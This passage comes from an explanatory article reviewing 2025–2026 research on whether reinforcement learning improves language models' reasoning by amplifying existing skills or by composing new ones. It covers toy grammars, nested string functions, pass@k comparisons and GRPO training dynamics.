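On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 improved but pass@128 did not change, whichever range the model had trained on. Pass@128 was already so high that it had little room to rise. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, however, raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42%.

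Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", meaning problems that the model usually fails in one attempt but sometimes solves when given many. This fits GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. The researchers recommend choosing training problems from this range and measuring it again as the model improves.

The gains at 15 to 20 operations are hard to explain as amplification alone, because the model was not trained on problems that long at any stage. Still, the base model might be able to solve some of these problems, but too rarely to succeed in 128 attempts.

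How much reinforcement learning improved the model also depended on pretraining. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of the longest problems in the pretraining data and kept the reinforcement learning the same. More long problems always led to a better final model. But the largest gain from reinforcement learning, more than 22 points of pass@128 at 15 to 20 operations, came when those problems made up only 20% of the data. With 50%, the base model was stronger and had less room to improve. A large gain from reinforcement learning can therefore be a sign of incomplete pretraining.

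### How much pretraining a new setting needs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could transfer a skill from one setting to another. They pretrained models on zoo problems of every length from 2 to 20 operations, plus a small share of school problems with only 2 operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on zoo and school problems equally, at every length.

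When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not produce a model that could solve the longer ones. When they made up 1%, it produced a model that could solve even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. These models had learned long calculations from the zoo problems and basic school vocabulary from the short school problems, and reinforcement learning combined the two, which is close to the composition view.

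The 1% figure is not a general threshold. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens of school problems, and even the insufficient 0.1% is about 10 million. The content of the school problems also mattered. In a related experiment, they again made up 0.1% of pretraining but covered all lengths, and reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone then substantially improved performance on school problems. When pretraining included only two-operation school problems, at 1%, the model also needed school problems during reinforcement learning. Making them 1% or less of the reinforcement learning data had little effect, while 10% raised pass@128 by more than 76 points.

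*Physics of Language Models* (2026) supports the view that models have to learn basic skills before fine-tuning. In its experiments, fine-tuning the whole model could make up for weak skills only if it lasted about as long as pretraining, which amounts to pretraining again.

### Dividing a fixed budget with mid-training

Mid-training can supply some of what pretraining left out, but it uses computing power that could go to reinforcement learning. To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues expressed both in mid-training tokens. Mid-training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, takes about 10, because it generates each attempt and compares it with a reference model before updating the weights. With six attempts per problem and 2,048 tokens per attempt, reinforcement learning on one problem takes as much computing power as mid-training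 on 20,480 tokens.

Mid-training and reinforcement learning both used mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations. On new problems of that length, pass@1 was highest when 80% of the budget went to mid-training and 20% to reinforcement learning. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the reverse split worked better, and combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

That advantage shrank as computing power increased. At budgets equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems, although the combination stayed ahead on pass@1. Mid-training may mainly shorten the early period in which few attempts succeed, which would matter less in a longer training run.

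The team also tried basing 80% of the reward on correct steps and 20% on the answer. This raised pass@1 by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The improvement is consistent with the theory of process rewards, but the evaluation also required correct steps, so part of the gain may come from training on something closer to the test.

### A grammar that exposes new kinds of step

A long arithmetic problem uses the same kinds of steps as a short one. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) looked for new kinds of steps. Their setup has an alphabet of 20 letters and rules that each replace a letter with a string of two to six letters. No two rules produce the same string, so a model can also apply every rule in reverse, contracting a string into a single letter.

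Suppose the rules allow the contractions ae → c, bc → a and dff → b. To contract the string bae, a model can first replace ae with c, which gives bc, and then replace bc with a. It could also write bae → a directly. Because the researchers know all the rules, they can sort every contraction into one of four types:

| Type | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | ae → c | applies one rule |
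| Macro | bae → a | merges contractions that depend on each other |
| Parallel | dffae → bc | makes two independent contractions at once |
| Spurious | bae → b | follows from no combination of the rules |

The researchers pretrained a 12-layer transformer on random chains of expansions and contractions, applied one rule at a time. For reinforcement learning, they repeatedly expanded a single letter and gave the model the resulting string to contract back. The reward was 1 if the solution had the right format and ended with the right letter, even if it included spurious contractions that broke the rules.

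A limit of 256 tokens set the difficulty. At level 1, a solution made of primitive contractions fits within the limit. At level 2 it is one step too long, at level 3 two steps, and so on up to level 5. The base model rarely got past the limit, even with many attempts at the 16 test problems on each level:

| Level | Share of reinforcement learning problems | Base model, pass@64 | Base model, pass@1024 |
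|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | none | 0% | 0% |

After GRPO training, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The experiment shows that the model learned shorter valid procedures, and that pretraining contained no examples of them. The base model might still have been able to solve some of these problems by ordinary steps with a higher token limit, so the results don't establish that it was incapable of reaching the answers.

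Early in training, successful solutions consisted mostly of primitive contractions, which became more reliable, so results up to iteration 5,000 showed only amplification. The shortcuts became common later, with macros beginning to spread after about 5,000 iterations and overtaking primitive contractions at around 12,500. Parallel contractions increased later still. The model discovered new macros fastest at around 10,000 iterations, and by the end, most of the macros in its solutions were ones it had already used at earlier checkpoints.

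### Why copying successful attempts reached a plateau

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Both methods used the same problems, the same reward and four attempts per problem. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then levelled off while GRPO kept improving, and the gap was widest on the hardest problems.

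The cause was not a lack of exploration. Rejection fine-tuning produced plenty of non-primitive contractions, but most of them were spurious. GRPO produced fewer spurious ones and more valid macros, because it also learns from failures. Take a group of G attempts with n successes, and a particular contraction that occurs in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO changes the frequency of that contraction roughly in proportion to

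√(n(G − n)) · [k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)]

If two of four attempts succeed, and a spurious contraction occurs in one success and both failures, the result is 2 · (1/2 − 1) = −1, so GRPO makes that contraction less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to reproduce the contraction from the success that contains it, along with the useful steps around it.

With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction, which helps explain why rejection fine-tuning starts so well. Its later plateau may also depend on the lenient reward. If the checker had rejected every solution with an invalid step, the model would have had no spurious contractions to copy.

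### Skills practised in sequence

The researchers then changed the pretraining data to find out what the shortcuts depended on. At each step in a pretraining chain, their program chose at random among the possible moves, with a set weight on contractions. If three expansions and one contraction were possible, a weight of 1 gave the contraction a 1 in 4 chance, and a weight of 4 gave it a 4 in 7 chance. A higher weight therefore produced more contractions and longer runs of them.

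Models pretrained with a high weight developed macros and parallel contractions earlier and used them more, while models pretrained with a low weight never did so reliably. Abdulsalam and colleagues made a control dataset to separate the effect of the number of contractions from the effect of their order. It had about the same share of contractions as data with a weight of 2, but fewer of them in a row. The model trained on it behaved much like the one trained with a weight of 1.

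The base model therefore had to practise contractions in succession before reinforcement learning could compress them; frequency alone was not enough. This qualifies the composition view here, because pretraining supplied both the separate skills and short stretches of the procedure that use those skills in sequence.

### The same test on a larger pretrained model

In the grammar, the macro bae → a is always the same string, so a model could memorise it. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B with Boolean circuits, which combine true and false values through logic gates. For example, A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A, because B XOR B is always false and A XOR false equals A. A model can work through those two steps or write A directly.

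The researchers replaced the gate names with unfamiliar tokens to keep the model from relying on logic it had learned in pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model what the tokens meant and how to remove one gate at a time. GRPO then rewarded correct final answers of at most 128 tokens.

Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but few of the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at the four harder levels. All of these solutions used a valid macro, and none relied on an invalid step.

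The macros also worked with new variable names. The model correctly used the two that training had required in all 42 cases where they applied. It also used a related one that training had not required, X OR (Y XOR Y) → X, in 7 of 9 cases. But it never used (X AND Y) OR X → X in the 11 circuits where it could have. Unlike the three macros the model used, this one does not remove a part that always has the same value. The training therefore carried over to a close relative of the trained shortcuts, but there is no sign that it extended further. It is also uncertain again whether the model relied on its pretraining, since Qwen3-4B was already pretrained and unfamiliar tokens make it harder, but not impossible, for a model to use what it already knows about logic.

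### Why a score of zero does not contradict the barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that, in the worst case, outcome rewards require an exponential amount of training on problems where the base model does no better than guessing. The grammar model still learned to solve problems that its base model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts.

One reason is that a score of zero is consistent with a wide range of success rates. All 16,384 attempts at the 16 level 5 problems failed, which rules out an average success rate above roughly 1 in 5,500 with 95% confidence. The true rate could be one in a million or as low as random guessing. The difference matters because, under the theorem, a problem is within the base model's reach if the success rate shrinks no faster than some fixed power of the answer's length grows, whereas the success rate of guessing shrinks exponentially with length.

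The choice of training problems probably matters more. The model was not trained on levels 4 and 5, so it never had to earn a reward there. Training on level 1 gave it rewards from the start and made primitive contractions reliable. At levels 2 and 3, it was then rewarded for solutions short enough to fit the limit, and the macros it learned as a result also worked on longer problems. A worst-case theorem must also cover problems that have nothing useful in common.

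Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, worked out how this carrying over happens in a simplified one-layer transformer that already knows each single step and has to learn to apply the steps in order. For a problem with L steps, they show that the learning signal is roughly proportional to

Δ^L · (1 − Δ)

where Δ is the probability of the right step minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one. If Δ is 0.8, the signal is about 0.066 for a 5-step problem and 0.000009 for a 45-step problem. Suppose training on short problems raises Δ to 0.95 for every length. The signal from the 45-step problem then grows about 570-fold, to 0.005, while the signal from the 5-step problem falls to 0.039. In the full analysis Δ is lower for longer problems, so they take longer to catch up.

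The gaps between difficulty levels in the training problems affect whether a model learns the harder ones. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, a model trained on a mix of 5-, 15- and 45-step problems progressed from each length to the next. When the mix had only 5- and 35-step problems, accuracy on the longer ones stayed near zero throughout training.

Qwen models trained to multiply showed the same pattern. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to multiply three-digit or four-digit numbers within 100 training steps. When trained only on five-digit numbers, it still scored zero after 1,000 steps. In mixed training with small gaps between lengths, longer numbers became learnable shortly after the next shorter ones, without any planned order. With larger gaps, scores on the longest numbers in the mix stayed at zero.

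Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that a small transformer learns to follow a chain to its end, link by link, if enough training examples start near the end. The model can then handle longer chains than it trained on. Without such examples, its behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training.

### What toy worlds cannot show

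In most of these experiments, harder problems are longer versions of easy ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this as a major limitation of their work, since hard problems in practice may differ from easy ones in many ways. If a proof depends on an idea that no easier problem requires, a model trained on easier problems may never learn to find that proof.

Primitive skills are also easy to count in toy settings, because a given contraction rule is either in the grammar or not. Nobody has a comparable list of skills for algebra or programming, or a count of how often each one occurs in a web corpus, so developers cannot apply a figure such as 1% exposure directly to their own data.

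Results from small models cannot establish what happens in large ones. In *Echo Chamber*, the preferred format changed between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, and the largest released models have hundreds of times more. The grammar experiment shows that reinforcement learning can build a procedure never demonstrated in pretraining, but it does not measure how much of a commercial model's improvement comes from this.

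## Experiments on combining skills the model already has

Researchers can run similar tests on released models by teaching them a few invented skills and recording every combination the models practise. Several teams have done this with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They teach single operations with supervised fine-tuning, withhold the combinations, and then test whether the models learn to combine the operations through reinforcement learning. The composition view predicts that they will, but the teams' results conflict, even on tasks that look much alike.

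### Nested string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that each transform a string. The functions had meaningless names, so the model could not guess what they did. The researchers showed it each function's code and collected its correct solutions to problems that each used one function. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to remember what each name meant.

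For example, func_2 removes vowels and func_16 removes adjacent repeated letters. To compute func_16(func_2("banana")), the model must apply the inner function first, which gives "bnn", and then the outer one, which gives "bn". In the opposite order, func_16 leaves "banana" unchanged and func_2 then gives "bnn". A third function that appends the reversed string would turn "bn" into "bnnb".

During reinforcement learning, the researchers hid the code from the model, gave it 16 attempts at each problem, and rewarded only a correct final string. They trained it on nested functions from one part of the list and tested it on nested functions from the rest, so it had practised every test function alone but never inside a nested problem.

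After reinforcement learning on problems that nested two functions, the model solved 64% of new two-function problems. Its accuracy also rose from about 5% to nearly 30% on three functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although no training problem nested more than two. With the same amount of reinforcement learning on single functions, accuracy reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% on two and near zero on three or more.

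Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems. That model reached 15% on two functions and never exceeded 2.6% on three. The comparison provides little evidence about supervised training on expertly written solutions, because the model was trained only on solutions it had generated itself.

Training on nested problems also changed the model's errors. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the model's answers to three-function problems. Before this training, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting and over a third misread it. After reinforcement learning on problems that nest two functions, none ignored it, 28% were correct, and 55% handled the nesting properly but made a mistake inside one function. One problem asked for two strings interlaced letter by letter, followed by a third string with its vowels removed. The model trained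 on single functions interlaced the first two strings and stopped, while the model trained on two-function problems also added the third.

On one- and two-function problems, the starting model caught up with more attempts, as the amplification view predicts. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues take this as clear evidence of a new skill, but any improvement in a very small success rate also produces a growing lead at first. If training raised the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the gap would be under 0.1 points with one attempt and 54 points with 1,024, and it would close only with many more attempts. The changed errors are better evidence, since they show that the model had started to handle the nesting, which it had mostly ignored before.

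### Transfer to a number puzzle

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). They fine-tuned a model on the basics of both tasks, then applied reinforcement learning only on nested string problems. The model solved 35% of three-number puzzles, compared with 17% without reinforcement learning and about 20% after reinforcement learning on single string functions. On four-number puzzles it reached about 6%, while the other two models were near zero. A model with the same training on nested strings but no Countdown fine-tuning failed completely.

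According to the preprint's abstract, the model had never trained on any compositional problem in the second task. The conference version, *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* (2026), limits this claim to reinforcement learning. The narrower wording seems right, because a model that already solves 17% of three-number puzzles can combine arithmetic operations to some extent. String training made it better at this, which is still surprising because the two tasks have so little in common.

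### When examples of combination were necessary

*Select and Improve* reports the opposite result with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The problems use arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around after 10, and replace the digits with arbitrary symbols. Some ask for the result of a series of operations, and others give the result and ask for the unknown starting number. Combined problems link several of these. In one, an unknown number multiplied by 5 gives 5, so it is 1. Adding that 1 to a second unknown gives 1, so the second unknown is 0.

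The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on single problems only and another on single problems plus some two-part ones. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part examples improved substantially on these longer problems. The other did not improve at all, although it had learned to solve the separate parts. The researchers note the tension with Yuan's result and conclude that some examples of combination seem essential in their setting. An important difference, however, is that Yuan's model started reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions, the shortest possible, while this one started on problems with at least three parts.

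In a second experiment from the same study, models learned whole methods: working forwards through the operations, backwards from the result, or both ways at random. They then trained with reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps.

| Methods in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
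| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could already use both methods learned to work forwards when computing a result and backwards when finding an unknown. Neither of the others learned the method it lacked. The backward-only model's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems suited to its method but stayed at about 12% on the rest.

### Two measurements before training

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities has no general answer, because it depends on the model's state beforehand. Qu proposes two measurements of that state. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, in practice pass@k at the largest k the researcher can afford. It is closely related to coverage. Primitive coverage is how well the model carries out each step when the prompt supplies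 the right intermediate result and names the operation. For a solution with several steps, Qu takes the lowest accuracy among them:

c(x) = min_j q_j

where q_j is the probability that the model performs step j correctly on its own. A model that performs three steps at 99%, 98% and 40% has a primitive coverage of 40%, since one unreliable step can block the solution.

If both measurements are high, Qu expects amplification. If the model can do each step but rarely produces a full solution, it is composition-limited. If it also fails some of the steps, it is acquisition-limited and probably needs more supervised training or mid-training first. If it produces full solutions but fails the single-step tests, that suggests a faulty measurement or a solution by some other route. The boundaries between these cases depend on thresholds the researcher has to choose, and Qu offers no principled way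 to set them.

Qu tested this on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping around after 9. Applying F and then G to 82715 gives 27158 and then 57158. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Reinforcement learning rewarded only solutions with every step correct. The table gives pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after it, averaged over three runs:

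| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| F only, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

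In the second row, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly in isolation, but none solved any combined test problem in 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning improved Gemma but not the two Qwen models. Qu found a likely reason in Gemma's training logs, which was that before reinforcement learning it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That is at least 6 successes in 128,000 attempts, or about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would contain no success about 64% of the time, so Gemma's initial test score of zero was unsurprising.

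The last row fits the framework poorly. These models had seen G only within combined examples and scored about zero when asked to perform G alone, yet they used it correctly in some full solutions and improved with reinforcement learning. Testing a step in isolation can therefore miss a skill that the model can use only as part of a larger solution. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts.

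### Rewarding single skills or whole tasks

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, asked which kind of problem to reward. They represented a task as a graph in which each node is one use of a skill and each arrow passes a result to a later node. The simplest graphs are chains that repeat one skill, harder ones are chains that switch between skills, and the hardest split into branches whose results the model must then merge.

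He and colleagues used tasks from computer science. In one, the model starts with the array [1, 2, 3] and must insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, counting from zero. The array becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3] and finally [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on single operations and another on whole sequences. Training on single operations usually improved those operations but did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The same pattern appeared in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chains with several skills.

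The difference was largest on branching tasks, where training on single operations barely changed accuracy on whole tasks. But the starting model was already nearly perfect at single operations, so it had little to learn from them. If it succeeded 98% of the time, about 90% of its groups of five attempts would contain only successes and provide no training signal.

He and colleagues also give a bound that explains why skill at single steps need not carry over. If a model has an error rate ε on single steps, its chance of failing a whole task is at most

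C · ε

where C measures how well training on single steps covers the situations that arise in the middle of a task. For a task of T steps, C is at least T. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the best the bound can guarantee is a failure rate of no more than 20%. If some mid-task situations are rare in single-step training, C is larger and the guarantee is weaker. In the other direction the bound has no such factor. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the answer, a model that rarely fails whole tasks must rarely fail that step.

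A small trial with requests that require calling software tools showed the same asymmetry. Training on whole sequences produced only modest gains on tasks that needed a skill absent from training.

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference using Yuan's string functions. After fine-tuning on solutions to three-function problems, their model solved 4.8% of new four-function problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while the same number of steps on three-function problems raised it to 42.6%. When they removed a third of the functions from reinforcement learning, accuracy fell on problems that used those functions. Adding them back only as single functions did not help much on deeper problems, but adding them back in combinations did. This qualifies Yuan's result on withheld functions, because a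 model may learn to nest functions in general and still do better with those it has practised nesting.

The model had seen combinations of skills during supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning can discover them unaided. Reinforcement learning worked best when the two stages used different combinations. Performance on new combinations was weakest when supervised fine-tuning had already covered every combination used in reinforcement learning.

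### Did pretraining already teach composition?

In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) suggest that Yuan's positive result may depend on pretraining. Llama's pretraining data included many examples of people combining operations on text, so reinforcement learning could have brought out an existing ability. Ma and Anand's task is set in a specialised programming language with 119 operations on coloured grids, which the base model could not use before fine-tuning. The model receives three pairs of input and output grids and has to write a program that turns each input into its output. The researchers filtered out two-operation problems that a single operation could solve.

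After supervised training on 450 single-operation examples, Qwen3-8B solved none of 500 two-operation problems in 512 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning from such a starting point also produced no real combinations, but this is limited evidence because three of the four runs had obvious faults: a learning rate that was too low, a penalty that was too strong, or the loss of the single-operation skill.

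The pretraining explanation is plausible, and it agrees with the grammar experiment, in which macros depended on practice with successive contractions in pretraining. But the grid programs are nested function calls, which are common in ordinary code. The score of zero shows that the model did not know this particular language, but it may still have learned to combine functions. And the pretraining data for Qu's Qwen models surely included many instructions to do one thing and then another, yet the models could not combine two simple operations on digits, so general exposure to composition was evidently not enough for them.

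### How often does the model earn a reward?

The frequency of reward explains more of the results. Kong and colleagues show that, when a useful event occurs in a fraction p of a model's attempts, reinforcement learning favours it with a strength proportional to

p(1 − p) · Δ

where Δ is how much the event raises the chance of success. If the model never combines two skills, p is zero and there is nothing to reinforce.

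Yuan's starting model already solved some two-function problems. If it did so 10% of the time, 81% of its groups of 16 attempts would include a success. Rewards were even more common in Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. Their questions combine facts a model has memorised with facts in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a newspaper's new chief editor, and the model has to recall the editor's business partner. After supervised training on the two skills separately, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 24% to 35% of combined questions correctly, depending on how unfamiliar they were. Reinforcement learning then brought large gains, but much smaller ones for models that lacked either skill. Cheng and colleagues say that reinforcement learning synthesised a new ability, but the model was already succeeding once in every three or four attempts, so amplification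 of what it could already do could account for much of the improvement.

The failures are also consistent with this explanation. Qu's Qwen models had no observed successes, while Gemma improved after a handful of successes. *Select and Improve* attributes the difference it found to the skill itself, but the two-part examples probably made successes on three-part problems more common.

Ma and Anand's later experiments show that frequency is only part of the explanation. With 100 two-operation examples in supervised training, their model succeeded in 2% of attempts, but GRPO raised pass@64 by only about 2 points, and the gain disappeared at 512 attempts. Part of the reason may be that the successes were concentrated in a minority of problems. If every problem had a 2% success rate, pass@64 would be 73%, but it was about 20%, so the model had nothing to learn from on most problems. Partial credit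 for correct pieces of a program should have helped with those problems, but it brought no detectable gain.

### Following instructions or finding the operations

This remaining failure may come from the type of task. A nested string problem specifies which functions to apply and in what order. Once the model has learned to work from the inside outwards, it can apply the same rule to every pair of functions. A grid problem gives only examples, so the model has to find the operations itself. With 119 operations there are more than 14,000 ordered pairs, and learning to recognise one pair may not help much with recognising another.

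The type of task cannot explain the other failures, because the problems in Qu's study and in *Select and Improve* also state which operations to use. These failures most likely have two different causes. Qu's models almost never produced a solution that could be rewarded. Ma and Anand's fine-tuned model produced some, but learning from them did not help it find others.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

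A first test could take Qu's two Qwen models that know F and G separately and change only the number of attempts per problem, from dozens to many thousands, without showing them new examples. If the models began to improve soon after their first successes, the earlier failure must have come from a lack of rewards, but it must have had another cause if they still did not improve after many successes.

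To test the role of pretraining, researchers would need to train small models from scratch on two versions of a corpus, one with sequences of operations and one with the same operations only in isolation. They would then teach both models the same new string functions. The first model would probably succeed more often from the start, so they would have to choose problems on which both models had equal success rates before reinforcement learning. If the models learned different things from equally frequent rewards, that would point to pretraining as the cause.

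An experiment with the same functions could also test the effect of the task. One version would ask for func_16(func_2("banana")), and the other would show that "banana" becomes "bn" and ask which functions produced it. Suppose both versions began with equal success rates, spread across a similar share of the problems. If only the first led to progress on new pairs of functions, the difficulty would lie in finding the operations. Comparing Yuan's experiment with Ma and Anand's cannot isolate the effect of the task, because the two also differ in pretraining exposure and reward frequency.

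## Comparing released models before and after reinforcement learning

Experiments with invented functions show what reinforcement learning can do under chosen conditions. To learn what it has done for released models, researchers give the versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same problems. If the training only amplifies abilities the model already had, the earlier version should eventually solve every problem the later one solves.

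### The base model catches up

Most of this debate goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025), which compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions that other teams had trained with RLVR on mathematics. The tests ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME competition problems. Every model answered without worked examples in the prompt, at a temperature of 0.6, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt and 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem.

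The trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

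They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO and followed it over time:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 rose throughout while pass@256 fell, even on the problems the model trained on. But with three of the six algorithms tested, the model ended level with the base model or slightly above it on new problems at k = 256.

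A correct final answer may be a lucky guess, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one valid solution to 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25 and gave at least one valid solution to 23. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six.

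Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. In contrast, a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored clearly higher than its base model at every k they tested.

### How the curves cross

A model can improve greatly on average after training and still fall behind its base model at large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 2% of attempts. After training, the model solves one of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but the base model overtakes the trained model at 35 attempts. With 128 attempts, the base model has about a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model averages 50%.

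Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, found pairs of problems that a model solved equally often before reinforcement learning but at very different rates afterward. One 1.5-billion-parameter model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

Such losses were rare. Training improved average performance on hard problems, including many that the starting model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts. But on 2% to 3% of the problems the starting model could solve, the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake. Most of these problems stayed unsolved even when Yang supplied up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. They were test problems, so this tendency presumably carried over from training on other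 problems.

### How many crossings are real

Yang also tested whether published crossings could be noise. Estimates at neighboring values of k, such as 50 and 51, come from the same attempts, so a few unlucky problems can push a whole stretch of the curve below zero. Yang therefore required evidence, for the curve as a whole, that the trained model was ahead at some smaller k and behind at some larger one. Four of the nine released models tested came from Yue's study, and all four of their curves visibly crossed. Of the nine, only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Yue's study met the standard. It passed narrowly, and no model passed after a correction for the number of tests.

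The other crossings may still be real. By Yang's calculation, the test had only a 14% chance of confirming one of them with the 1,000 problems available, and those problems did not include Minerva, where Yue and colleagues reported a large gap.

The limit on response length turned out to matter as well. A response that hits the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, and models usually ramble more before reinforcement learning. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 31% of one starting model's attempts ran out of room, compared with 12% after training, and the curves did not cross. At 32,000 tokens, they clearly did. Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 new competition problems:

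| Trained model | Lead with 1 attempt (points) | Lead with 128 attempts (points) | Crossing confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

All four had started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so these are not strictly comparisons with a base model. Yang also ran GRPO on a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, four times with different settings. Each resulting model fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and was still behind at 4,096. Whether a trained model falls behind its starting model as k grows therefore depends on the model and the training, and the confirmed losses are much smaller than the gains at k = 1.

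### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With a thousand attempts, a model can get the right answer by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 tries. Chance helps a base model more than one trained with reinforcement learning, because the base model's answers are more varied.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a trained version that Yue and colleagues had also tested. A smaller reasoning model judged each solution several times, and they checked some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained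 model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to K = 1,024.

The two models differed little on MATH-500 and the AMC 2023 competition because the base model also soon found valid solutions. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

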